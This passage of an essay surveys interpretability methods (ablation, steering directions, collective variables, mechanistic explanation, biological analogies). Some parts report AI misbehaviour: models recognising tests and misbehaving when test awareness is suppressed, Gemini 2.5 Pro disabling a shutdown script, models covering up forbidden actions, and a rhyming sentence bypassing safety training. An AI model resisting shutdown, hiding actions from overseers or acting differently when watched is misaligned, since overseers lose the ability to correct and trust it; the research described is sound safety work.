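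The evidence doesn't establish even this much. An aeroplane that stays in the air after losing an engine still flies by means of its engines. A network may likewise have several components that can do the same job, or many layers that each improve an estimate slightly, and either arrangement is a mechanism. The findings do show that a small change after removing a component is weak evidence that the component does nothing.

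### Reading and steering a direction

Zou and colleagues based their alternative on a contrast in neuroscience. What they call the Sherringtonian view explains cognition by the connections between individual neurons in circuits, while the Hopfieldian view explains it by patterns of activity across populations of neurons, which scientists can study without following each connection. They placed mechanistic interpretability in the Sherringtonian tradition and proposed representation engineering as a counterpart to the Hopfieldian one. They also cited Anderson to support choosing units that suit the phenomenon.

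Their basic method finds a direction for a concept. The researcher gives the model a set of texts, typically between 5 and 128, and asks about the concept, for example how truthful each statement is. The researcher records the model's activations, usually at the last token of the question, then takes the differences between pairs of these activation vectors and finds the direction along which the differences vary most. The dot product of that direction with the activation vector for a new text gives a score for the concept.

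To steer the model, the researcher replaces R with a new vector R′ in one of three ways:

R′ = R ± v

R′ = R + sign(R·v) v

R′ = R − (R·v / ‖v‖²) v

The first pushes the activations toward or away from the concept, the second strengthens whichever tendency is already there, and the third removes the concept's direction. A researcher can set the strength of the push by multiplying v by a number.

Zou and colleagues tested the reading method on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. They compared three ways of choosing an answer: taking the one to which the model assigns the highest probability, prompting the model to rate how truthful each answer is, and reading the truthfulness direction. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three sizes of the Llama 2 chat model. The last column gives ranges across three sets of texts used to find the direction.

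| Model size | Most probable answer | Model's own rating | Truthfulness direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31.0 | 32.2 | 55.0–58.9 |
| 13 billion | 35.9 | 50.3 | 49.6–54.2 |
| 70 billion | 29.9 | 59.2 | 65.9–69.8 |

The direction carries information that the usual way of scoring answers misses. But in the two larger models, asking for a rating recovers most of the gain, and for the middle model one of the three directions did slightly worse than asking. Steering, which changes the activations, gives stronger evidence because it shows that they affect what the model does. Zou and colleagues used it to increase honesty and raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by 18.1 percentage points. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that later work used the approach to make models forget dangerous knowledge and resist adversarial attacks.

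These results are useful, but they still rely on decomposition. A direction shared by a population of neurons is itself a component, the same kind of object as a latent in a sparse autoencoder. Removing it with the third formula is an ablation. The two methods differ mainly in where the directions come from. Representation engineers start from a concept they have chosen, while an autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions without a concept specified in advance. Reading a direction also has some of the familiar pitfalls. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that patching a set of directions can activate an alternative pathway, making the directions seem to do a job they don't normally do.

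Interactions between layers complicate this approach too. Changing an early layer can weaken the effect of steering vectors computed in advance for later layers. Zou and colleagues therefore suggest changing one layer at a time, starting with the earliest, and recalculating the next vector after each change.

### Pressure without molecules

*Interpretability through two lenses*, an essay posted in August 2025, goes further than representation engineering in seeking simplicity. It compares the search for features and circuits to biology, with its long catalogues of species and pathways, and calls for an approach closer to physics, with a few collective variables and some laws that hold for many different models.

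The standard example is the pressure of a gas. Suppose a molecule of mass m travels back and forth at speed v between two walls a distance L apart. Each time it hits a given wall it delivers a push of 2mv, and it returns after a time 2L/v, so its average force on the wall is mv²/L. Adding up N molecules and dividing by the area of the wall gives

P = N m ⟨v²⟩ / V

where V is the volume of the box and ⟨v²⟩ is the average squared speed in that direction. This average stays the same as long as the temperature does, so halving the volume doubles the pressure. Nobody needs to know what any particular molecule is doing. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and the random differences between them cancel so well that the pressure typically fluctuates by less than one part in a hundred billion.

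Physicists can derive the relation between a gas's pressure and volume from its molecules in a few lines, but people discovered and used the relation long before they agreed that molecules existed. A collective variable can therefore be useful even if no one can derive it from the parts.

Some aspects of neural network training can be described without studying each neuron, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* collects many examples. Within one family of architectures, a model's loss on new data falls as a predictable power law in the amount of computation, the amount of data and the size of the network. In certain limits of very wide networks, theorists can describe all the neurons in a layer with a single probability distribution.

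Another example is sharpness, a single number that measures how steeply the loss curves in its most curved direction. Along a direction with curvature λ, the loss is roughly ½λw², where w is the distance from the minimum. A training step with learning rate η changes w to (1 − ηλ)w, so w grows in size with each step if λ is larger than 2/η. When researchers train typical networks on the full dataset at every step, the sharpness climbs to about 2/η and then stays close to it. With a learning rate of 0.01, that is about 200, however the individual weights change.

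These laws precisely describe how training goes and how well the result performs, but they explain very little about how a trained model reaches a particular answer. They may also be unusual. According to the same paper, most large-scale statistics of a network follow no simple general law, or at least seem not to until someone plots them against the right quantity. No one can yet reliably predict the exponents of the power laws.

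### The odd sentence

A commenter on *Interpretability through two lenses* raised probably the most serious objection to the physics version. People can sometimes get a model to ignore its safety training with a single rhyming sentence. A variable that averages over millions of parameters would miss the event that safety researchers need to prevent.

An average can hide a large change that happens rarely. Suppose a model's average loss is 2, and a strange sentence raises the loss to 10 on one prompt in 10,000. The average then rises by only 0.0008. The effect of one odd molecule in a gas disappears among the others, but attention in a language model can amplify the effect of one odd sentence until it changes the whole response.

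The essay's author replied that features and circuits are still useful, and that a "second law" for language models might be a general guide without being precise or practical, like the rule that perpetual motion is impossible. This reply concedes most of the objection. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* likewise says that the emerging theory puts accurate predictions of the average case ahead of guarantees about the worst case. That is a reasonable choice for a theory of training, but safety researchers most need the worst-case guarantees.

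The objection is weaker when researchers compute collective variables separately for each response, because an odd sentence that changes the model's course may also change the variables. The same reader noted that physics also covers abrupt changes, such as phase transitions, so a physical approach doesn't have to rely only on smooth averages.

### How much different networks have in common

If different networks obey shared laws, they should resemble one another in some measurable way. *Interpretability through two lenses* cites two main kinds of evidence.

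Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, trained image classifiers in 2,296 configurations, varying the architecture, size, training method and starting weights. They saved each one at about 70 points during training, which gave them 151,407 models, and compared the models by the probabilities they assigned to the training images. Although these probabilities form a space of 450,000 dimensions, three dimensions captured 76% of the pattern of distances between models, and 50 captured 98%. Larger networks followed much the same path as smaller ones of similar design, but faster.

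This regularity is striking, but it concerns only what the networks predict, and two networks can move through the same sequence of predictions while computing them differently. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, found that linear models, which have almost no internal mechanism to discover, follow paths similar to those of deep networks. The paper attributes the pattern largely to the task, because a few directions account for most of the variation in real images, text and sound. So the regularity may well be universal while reflecting the data more than the networks.

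The second kind of evidence concerns internal activations. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed in 2024, increasingly capable models converge on a shared representation of the world, even when one learns from images and another from text. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that common similarity measures exaggerate this convergence. Some give wider networks higher scores even when the networks have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, so deeper models get more chances to match by luck. Two 48-layer models have 2,304 pairs, compared with 144 for two 12-layer models.

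Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling which item in one model corresponded to which in the other, recalculating the best match, and counting only the similarity that exceeded it. Most of the convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but agreement on which items are each other's nearest neighbours remained.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) recovered part of the larger claim. It linked all the items in each model by the shortest possible network of connections, called a minimum spanning tree, and counted the connections that two models shared. This agreement also tended to grow with the models' capacity, so it extends beyond close neighbours. But when the lengths of the connections also had to match, agreement fell and the trend flattened. Models seem to converge on which things are related and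 much less on how far apart they are. This common structure is real, but it is far from an equation like the one for pressure.

### Macrostates in a language model

The closest thing to a pressure gauge for a language model comes from Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*. They train a small network to compress the activations at one middle layer, for all the tokens so far, into 128 numbers that they call a macrostate. A second small network learns to predict the next macrostate from the current one alone:

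zₜ₊₁ ≈ T(zₜ)

If a macrostate predicts its own next value well, it contains most of the information that matters for its future, much as a physicist can predict the pressure of a gas from its volume and temperature. In every combination of model and dataset tested, these macrostates predicted their own next values better than raw activations or sparse autoencoder latents did.

When a model was solving mathematics problems, the macrostates fell into recognisable phases, such as restating the problem, manipulating symbols and checking a result. Ustaomeroglu and Qu could also often use the macrostates from the first 5% to 10% of a response to predict whether the model would give in when a user pressed it to accept a false claim or change its position. The predictions were best when they trained the macrostates with labelled examples of the behaviour, and clearly weaker, though still better than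 chance, without labels. A good general summary of a model's state therefore doesn't necessarily contain the variable that matters for a particular failure, which is a problem for failures nobody has thought of yet.

Simpler collective descriptions have achieved less so far. *Mean-Field Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) treats written-out reasoning as the gradual discovery of clues and gives one equation for the fraction of clues found. The equation fits part of the curve averaged over many responses and is not meant to describe any single response.

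Macrostates can also be used to steer a model. Ustaomeroglu and Qu pushed a model toward a phase in which it resolves ambiguities, and the expected behaviour appeared on 30 of 33 prompts, compared with 20 of 33 when they steered with sparse autoencoder latents. This is a good result for the top-down approach, but successful steering is limited evidence of understanding. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) cites the AxBench benchmark, in which prompting and further training often steered models better than interpretability methods did, though neither requires knowing what happens inside the model.

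Steering also failed in a way that the macrostates did not explain. When asked to add the whole numbers from 1 to 11, the model normally added them one at a time, but steering it toward the phase for recalling formulas made it use n(n+1)/2. When asked to add the numbers from 1 to 61, it used the formula from the start, and no steering made it add them one by one. Ustaomeroglu and Qu infer that steering can choose only among methods that are already plausible for the model on that prompt. They found this limit by experiment, and predicting it would probably require knowing what the later layers do with the altered activations.

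## The case for parts and organisation together

A third position is that researchers should take a network apart, but have explained it only when they can also say how the parts work together. This view comes mainly from the philosophy of science. William Bechtel and Robert Richardson's 1993 book *Discovering Complexity* describes a path that many discoveries of biological mechanisms followed. In *Dynamics and Decomposition* (1997), Bechtel summarised this path and defended it against critics who thought the mind was too interconnected to have parts.

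### From one part to an integrated system

Scientists often begin by assigning a whole activity to one component, which Bechtel and Richardson call direct localisation. In 1861, for example, Paul Broca attributed articulate speech to an area of the frontal cortex. Such claims are usually too simple, but Bechtel thinks they are a good place to start because new evidence can show clearly where they fail.

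Researchers then typically find several components that each do part of the job. In 1874, for example, Carl Wernicke distinguished several language tasks and assigned them to different brain areas. This approach, called complex localisation, assumes that information passes through the components in one direction. When researchers also find feedback, Bechtel and Richardson call the system integrated, and it can regulate itself as its surroundings change.

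The first two stages have clear counterparts in neural networks. Calling one neuron a cat detector is a direct localisation, and explaining an induction head by its two-step circuit is a complex one. The third stage fits transformers less well. Within a single pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so feedback in the strict sense arises only when the model processes tokens it has just produced. But one component can still modulate another within a pass.

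Bechtel asks surprisingly little of a component. It needs only "first-order independence", meaning that researchers can say what it does even though other components influence it. Bechtel gives no threshold for this, but a small example shows what is at stake. Let a and b be components that are either on (1) or off (0), and let the output be

y = a + b + c·a·b

If c is −0.2, switching a on raises the output by 1 when b is off and by 0.8 when b is on. We can fairly say that a raises the output by about 1 and treat b's influence as a correction. If c is −2, switching a on raises the output by 1 when b is off and lowers it by 1 when b is on. The average effect is zero, and we can't describe what a does without mentioning b.

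### The steam engine and the monkey

The philosopher Timothy van Gelder used James Watt's governor, a device that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed, to argue that a system can work without separate parts that each perform an operation. The engine's flywheel turns a spindle with two hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outward and a linkage begins to close the steam valve. A computer would do the same job in a series of distinct steps, but in Watt's device everything happens at once.

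Bechtel replied that the governor obviously has parts with different jobs. The valve controls the steam, and the arms turn the speed of the flywheel into an angle that the linkage can use. An engineer could even study the arms on a workbench. For ideal arms of length l on a spindle turning at speed ω, the angle θ from the vertical satisfies

cos θ = g / (lω²)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Arms half a metre long hang at about 44 degrees at 50 turns a minute, 60 degrees at 60 turns and 69 degrees at 70.

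How steady the engine will be depends on the whole loop, so this formula does not show it. Suppose a heavier load would slow the engine by 10 turns a minute without a governor, and for every turn lost, the linkage lets in enough steam to restore 9. The final drop d satisfies d = 10 − 9d, so the engine slows by only 1 turn a minute. An engineer needs to understand both the arms and the loop to explain this.

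Bechtel conceded to van Gelder that the jobs of the governor's parts do not match the steps someone would list by thinking about the task in advance. He concluded that people studying the brain should find out what its components do, instead of looking for the steps they would have listed. The same advice suits neural networks, since few people would have guessed that a network adds numbers by rotating around circles.

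The governor shows that a system can have distinct parts that continuously influence one another, but it has only a few parts, and someone designed it. Bechtel's other main example, the visual system of the macaque monkey, is closer to a neural network. In 1991, Felleman and van Essen described 32 regions in this system, with about 300 connections among them. That is roughly a third of the 992 possible one-way connections, and most run in both directions. Even so, researchers think that different regions process colour, shape and movement. Bechtel calls this arrangement weak modularity, in which components share information but make different contributions.

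The example is evidence against the critics' inference that the brain has no separable functions because it is densely wired. It tells us less about how independent the regions are, because counting connections doesn't measure their strength. In a transformer, such a count would be almost useless, since the residual stream lets every component affect every later one.

Bechtel also cites a neural network that Jacobs, Jordan and Barto built in 1991 from three smaller networks and a gate that selected which one would respond. The task was to report either what a letter was or where it was, and during training the two questions came to be handled by different networks. The researchers supplied the separate networks but did not program this assignment. The result shows that training can use an existing division, which is easier than creating one.

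### Putting the parts back

Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, want AI researchers to adopt the full range of strategies that biologists use. They object to what they call a divide-and-conquer strategy, which divides up the field's questions rather than the network. Researchers develop one method to show which inputs mattered for a decision, another to show what change would have reversed it, and so on. Each method may suit its purpose, but Kästner and Crook argue that even many such results together would not show how the system works as a whole.

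Kästner and Crook propose that researchers break a behaviour into smaller functions, assign each function to a component, test the assignments by experiment and then build the system back up, a step they call recomposition. Researchers would repeat these steps and share tools and concepts so that findings accumulate. Kästner and Crook admit that this takes more time and labour than developing single methods. They call the goal of explaining how a system's organisation produces its behaviour "holistic", and they see no conflict between this goal and reductionist methods.

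One example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Sticking a label with the word "phone" on an apple made CLIP classify the apple as a phone. A method that highlights important parts of an image would mark the label, but would not explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to understand. This is a good case for looking inside a model, but weaker support for recomposition, because most of the explanation comes from what individual neurons respond to.

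Biologists can explain how an organism's parts work together at several levels, from molecules to organs. Williams and colleagues think interpretability researchers should expect the same of neural networks. They criticise the search for a "One True Decomposition", a single natural way to divide a network that is correct whatever the researcher wants to know. In biology, for example, a physiologist may describe a mechanism in which the firing of a nerve cell is a simple event, while someone else describes the mechanism that produces the firing, the opening and closing of channels in the cell's membrane.

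Their alternative is explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding often requires several models suited to different aims. One division of a network might be best for controlling its outputs, another for understanding how it generalises, and a third for detecting deception. Sparse autoencoders of different sizes divide the same activations more coarsely or more finely, and many researchers take this as a sign that they have not yet found the right features. A pluralist can accept both the coarse and the fine division if each is useful for something.

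### From evidence to mechanism

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) try to specify what evidence a researcher needs before claiming to have found a mechanism, which neither recomposition nor pluralism does. They set out five principles, plus a preliminary one about measurement, and draw on neuroscience, including experiments on songbirds and mice.

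A hypothetical attention head, H, shows how the principles work. Suppose a language model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" instead of "is", and H, in one of the middle layers, attends strongly from "cabinet" back to "keys". This attention pattern suggests, but does not establish, that H makes the verb agree with its subject.

Every result depends partly on how researchers measure it. Suppose the model gives "are" a score of 5 and "is" a score of 3, and ablating H lowers the score for "are" to 3.5. An experimenter who only counts correct answers will see no effect, because "are" still scores higher. But the odds of "are" over "is" have fallen from about 7 to 1 to less than 2 to 1. The result may also depend on the kind of ablation.

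A head may not be the right unit to study. The information that the subject is plural might be spread over several heads, or occupy one direction within H's output. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis and checking the levels next to it. The experimenter could test whether the other heads still carry the information when H is left out, and whether H is enough by itself.

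Suppose a simple classifier can predict from the output of H whether the subject is singular or plural. This shows that the output contains this information, but the rest of the network may not use it. To test whether it does, the experimenter has to change that information alone and see whether the verb changes.

If it does, H is causally relevant, but its role is uncertain. At least three accounts of H predict that ablating it will make "are" less likely. H may copy the subject's grammatical number, copy the noun itself along with its number, or mark where the subject is so that later heads ignore "cabinet". Hu and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state the operation they think a component performs, and to look for interventions for which rival accounts predict different results. The table gives the predictions for three such interventions.

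| Possible role of H | Insert its output from "The key to the cabinet" | Insert its output from "The doors to the cabinet" | Ablate H on "The keys" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the subject's number | "is" becomes more likely | No change | "are" becomes less likely |
| Copies the noun and its number | "is" becomes more likely | Words about doors become more likely | "are" becomes less likely |
| Marks the subject's position | No change | No change | Little change, as no other noun competes |

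In practice the results would be less tidy, partly because later heads may compensate for the ablation.

Good evidence for H's role does not show how H fits into the rest of the computation. Suppose that H copies the subject's number and that a later head, K, also carries it. K might get the number from H, find it independently, or supply it only when H fails. To distinguish these cases, the experimenter can ablate H and measure the number signal in K. The signal should disappear if K depends on H, stay the same if K works independently, and grow if K is a backup. Learning how the parts are organised therefore requires measuring what happens between the intervention and the final output.

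Under the last principle, the researcher has to reconsider the choice of unit. If researchers retrain the model from different starting weights, a head in another layer might do H's job, or two heads might share it. In either case, something in the model would still carry the subject's number to the verb, so the explanation should be about that role instead of about H.

A researcher who followed these principles would avoid many common mistakes but could still reach a wrong answer. The table compares three accounts, and a fourth that nobody has thought of might fit all the results. Hu and colleagues also don't say how many tests are enough, which matters a great deal for a model with thousands of heads.

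A real example comes from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a set of preliminary research notes. Goel and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions, each with two possible answers, and it got all of them right. When they added a statement suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They traced the fall to attention heads. A head's attention score is the dot product of a query vector from the current position and a key vector from an earlier one. If a feature related to refusal adds r to the query q, and a feature that detects harm adds h to the key k, the score becomes

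(q + r)·(k + h) = q·k + q·h + r·k + r·h

The last term is present only when both features are active. Goel and colleagues found that this kind of interaction reduced the model's attention to the correct answer. Suppressing one refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%.

The recovery shows that the refusal feature is causally relevant. But the same recovery could occur if the feature changed the answer by some route other than attention, so the account of its role depends on the tracing and on tests of rival explanations. The explanation describes a relation between two features, which labelling each one separately would not have revealed.

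### Judging an account by its use

Some researchers no longer seek a complete account of parts and organisation, and judge an explanation mainly by what it lets them do. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind adopted this approach over the year before announcing the change in December 2025. The team was disappointed by the progress of ambitious reverse engineering, including its own. The obstacles it listed included superposition across layers, persistent errors in sparse autoencoders and networks' ability to compensate for ablations. It also thought newer models offered better things to study, since they now show behaviour such as scheming and awareness of being tested.

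The team's remedy is to use proxy tasks, which have measurable results and stand in for a larger safety goal. Its experience with sparse autoencoders explains why. Researchers on the team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately these networks reconstructed activations with few latents, but couldn't tell how useful a given improvement was. They learned more when they tested the prediction that classifiers built on a few latents would handle unfamiliar data better, and found it mostly false. The team still considers sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

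Nanda's team points to an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a success. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness from its activations, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. They had found the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, with only a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model.

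In another case, the team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. They read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. After they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This explanation was good enough for its purpose without involving any of the model's components.

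Lindsey gives more urgent reasons for the similar change at Anthropic. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why. A model's written reasoning may also become less informative, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has also proven difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is working well enough to support monitoring tools. Those tools are not yet a main line of defence.

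*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced one such translator, the natural language autoencoder. One copy of a language model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to rebuild the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output did not mention this. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward descriptions that are true to the model's computation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods.

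This turn has drawn criticism. One commenter on the DeepMind team's post argued that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements. A critical forum post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues that if researchers pursue understanding and task performance together, they will end up neglecting understanding in favour of the performance measure. It also objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a natural language autoencoder's description, and that the description may be invented.

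The criticism is a fair warning, but proxy tasks can also test understanding. Nanda's team cites an exercise in which researchers had to uncover a hidden goal that others had trained into a model. The more basic limitation is that researchers may succeed at a task and still learn little about the model's organisation. The Sonnet 4.5 result was valuable, but it did not show how the model recognises a test or how that recognition changes its behaviour.

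### Does the position predict anything of its own?

The combined view may not make different predictions from the other two. Careful parts-first researchers already study connections, and representation engineers already intervene on components. A note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer a model's behaviour, a result that both Bechtel and Olah would expect.

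First-order independence suggests a test. If a researcher can switch each of 20 components on or off, there are 20 separate effects to measure, 190 pairs, and just over a million combinations. If the separate effects predict the results of nearly all the combinations, describing parts one at a time is enough. If the predictions remain poor even after the researcher includes the pairs, the collective pattern is probably a better place to start. The combined view is most useful between these extremes, when the separate effects give a rough answer and a small number of interactions correct most of the error. Without some such limit, a defender of the combined view could call almost any network weakly modular.

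Pluralism carries a similar risk, because a researcher whose decomposition fails at one purpose can always propose another. Requiring exact reconstruction does not rule out many candidates either. There are infinitely many ways to rotate the axes of an activation space, and each gives a new set of components that add up to exactly the same vector. Williams and colleagues judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. This standard can count against a decomposition as long as researchers state the purpose beforehand and compare the result with simple alternatives. For example, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) includes random directions as a baseline in its argument that neurons are sparse and predictable units.

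By this standard, the verdict can depend on the task. Shone and Dunlap found that steering models through their neurons works about as well as using trained methods, but that neurons are usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text. A pluralist can therefore recommend neurons for steering and classifiers for detection.

Some disagreements about decomposition are also about facts, and choosing a purpose cannot settle them. One is whether the neuron that responds to cats and cars detects a V shape, as Cammarata thinks, or stores two unrelated features. This can be tested by showing the network suitable V shapes that belong to neither cats nor cars, since only the first view gives a reason to expect the neuron to respond. A pluralist may use neurons for some purposes and learned features for others, but still has to accept the result.

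## What biology's experience shows and how far it carries over

Supporters of all three positions use biology as evidence. Olah compares features to cells, Zou and colleagues take their preference for populations of neurons from neuroscience, and Bechtel bases his account of mechanisms largely on studies of the brain. Dissection has worked better in biology than its critics suggest, but in several well-understood cases, knowing the parts one at a time was not enough.

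### What dissection achieved

In the 1950s and 1960s, molecular biologists worked out how DNA carries hereditary information, how cells copy it, and how the sequence of a gene specifies the sequence of a protein. They did much of this by breaking cells open and studying the pieces in test tubes.

Medicine benefited too. People with phenylketonuria inherit two faulty copies of the gene for an enzyme that converts one amino acid, phenylalanine, into another, tyrosine. Phenylalanine, which is found in most protein, then builds up in the blood and damages the growing brain. Because doctors know this, they can test newborns and put affected babies on a diet low in phenylalanine, which prevents most of the damage.

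Kaiser notes that even scientists who stress the limits of reductionism usually concede successes of this kind. Researchers hoped that a few genetic variants would likewise explain cancer, diabetes and schizophrenia, but Kaiser reports that most are now sceptical of such claims about complex diseases.

### Why a list of genes was not enough

Pleiotropy, in which a single gene influences several traits, is one reason that labels such as "the gene for intellectual disability" are misleading. Untreated phenylketonuria often lightens the hair and skin as well as harming the brain, partly because the body makes pigment from tyrosine. Pleiotropy is less of a problem for a description of what a part does. The enzyme affected in phenylketonuria normally converts phenylalanine into tyrosine, and its various effects depend on what the rest of the body does with those two substances.

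Genes can also alter one another's effects, which geneticists call epistasis. In Labrador retrievers, one gene makes dark pigment black (B) or brown (b), and black is dominant. A second gene determines whether dark pigment reaches the coat at all, so a dog with two recessive copies (ee) is yellow whatever its first gene. When two BbEe dogs mate, on average a quarter of their puppies are yellow and three quarters of the rest are black, which gives 9 black, 3 brown and 4 yellow in every 16. The effect of b on a dog's coat therefore depends on the second gene. But two genes and one rule are enough to explain all three colors, so an interaction doesn't necessarily prevent understanding.

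Many traits depend on a large number of genes. In 2022, Loïc Yengo and colleagues analysed data from 5.4 million people and found 12,111 genetic variants associated with height. These accounted for about 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry, but only about 10% to 20% in other groups. The researchers got these figures by adding up the separate effects of the variants, so much of the variation in a trait can be predicted one cause at a time even when there are thousands of causes. But the list of variants is a poor explanation of height, because it doesn't show how a body grows and because many of the variants don't affect height themselves; people just tend to inherit them along with variants that do.

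### Knockouts and compensation

The closest equivalent to an ablation in genetics is a knockout, in which researchers disable a gene and see what goes wrong. Sometimes almost nothing goes wrong. In the 1980s, researchers found that switching on a gene called MyoD could turn connective-tissue cells in a dish into muscle cells, which suggested it was a master gene for muscle. But when Michael Rudnicki and colleagues bred mice without MyoD in 1992, the mice were fertile and had apparently normal muscle. A related gene, Myf5, was more active in them than usual. Mice without Myf5 also formed muscle, but in 1993 the researchers reported that mice lacking both genes had no skeletal muscle and died soon after birth.

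The single knockouts alone would have suggested that neither MyoD nor Myf5 mattered much for making muscle. The double knockout was also misleading, because the original Myf5 knockout had disturbed a neighbouring gene, Mrf4, as other researchers showed in 2004. Mice that lacked MyoD and Myf5 but had a working Mrf4 did form some skeletal muscle.

Baker's yeast shows how common silent knockouts are. It has about 6,000 genes, and in 2002 Guri Giaever and colleagues reported that only 1,105 of those they had deleted, or 18.7%, were essential for growth in a rich laboratory medium. The others seemed dispensable partly because the cells compensated for their loss and partly because growing in a rich medium was too easy a test. In 2008, Maureen Hillenmeyer and colleagues grew the deletion strains under hundreds of conditions, and 97% of the deletions affected growth in at least one of them. Similarly,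 a neural network component whose ablation changes nothing may have a backup, or its function may not be needed for the inputs tested.

Yeast geneticists have also tested genes in pairs. If losing one gene slows growth to 90% of normal and losing another slows it to 80%, losing both should slow it to about 72% (90% of 80%) if the two act independently. Michael Costanzo and colleagues built more than 23 million double mutants and reported in 2016 that about 550,000 pairs grew worse than this rule predicts and about 350,000 grew better. Together, these make up about 4% of the pairs. The rest showed no interaction that the experiment could detect, so the overall pattern is closer to Simon's well-insulated rooms than to a system in which everything depends on everything else.

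### What systems biology added

Biologists responded to these findings by trying to model many parts at once. Systems biology, which grew quickly from about 2000, combines large-scale measurements with mathematical models of how parts interact over time. In 2012, for example, Jonathan Karr and colleagues published a computer model of a whole bacterium, *Mycoplasma genitalium*, which has 525 genes. They divided the cell's activity into 28 processes, simulated each one separately for a second at a time, and shared the results among the processes before simulating the next second. This method applies Simon's idea of short-run independence. The model predicted with 79% accuracy whether the bacterium needs a given gene.

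Karr and colleagues drew on more than 900 earlier publications, most of which came from studying parts of cells separately. Systems biology seems to work best where biologists already know most of the parts, and they may not know them even in very simple cells. In 2016, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute built a bacterium with only 473 genes and did not know what 149 of them did.

Systems biology has achieved less with more complicated organisms, and it has not delivered the general understanding of complex cells that its early supporters hoped for. *A dynamical perspective*, a review of methods for measuring gene activity in single cells, concludes that in many cases scientists still have no satisfying mechanistic account of the networks that regulate genes, despite a wealth of data, and that modelling entire regulatory networks explicitly may not be feasible.

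### Fixing a radio

Lazebnik (2002), one of those supporters, thought biologists were held back by the way they describe their findings. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, he complained that the more facts biologists gathered about a process, the less they seemed to understand it. More than 23,000 papers had already been published on p53, a protein that suppresses tumours, yet its function seemed only to grow more mysterious.

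Lazebnik imagined biologists trying to repair a transistor radio with about 100 components, knowing only that it should play music. They would obtain many working radios, classify the parts by colour and shape, and remove them one at a time. One researcher would find that the music stops without a long metal rod and call it the Most Important Component. Another would find radios that play without the rod but need a graphite object, the Really Important Component. The argument would last until someone discovered a switch that determines which of the two a radio needs. (A reader who knows radios will recognise two aerials for different wavebands.)

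This approach would sometimes fix the radio, for instance if one part had visibly burnt out. It would probably fail if several adjustable parts were out of tune, because neither their appearance nor their connections would show it. Lazebnik argued that an engineer could fix the radio because engineers share a standard, quantitative language. A circuit diagram gives a capacitor's capacitance instead of its colour, and a trained reader can spot familiar modules, such as amplifiers.

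Lazebnik's radio story is an argument by analogy and proves nothing by itself, since he made up the biologists' mistakes. It doesn't argue against studying parts, because a circuit diagram consists of parts and their connections. His remedy was a quantitative description in a standard language. A neural network's weights and equations already provide a complete one, but people still can't explain the network by reading it. Interpretability researchers also have fewer familiar modules to look for than engineers, who recognise the modules in a radio because other engineers built it from them.

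### Three games on a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, carried out this kind of thought experiment as a real one. They applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and, in an almost identical version, in the Atari games console. Engineers understand the chip at every level, from single transistors to whole programs. Enthusiasts had photographed it, traced its wiring and written a simulator that gives the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment. Jonas and Kording used three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games, so they studied the chip as it started each one.

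"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that removed one transistor at a time from a simulated chip and checked whether each of three video games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 were needed for only one or two of the games. A neuroscientist who found a group of cells that an animal needs for just one behaviour might conclude that the cells are specialised for it. The same reasoning would wrongly imply that some of the chip's transistors are specialised for *Donkey Kong*.

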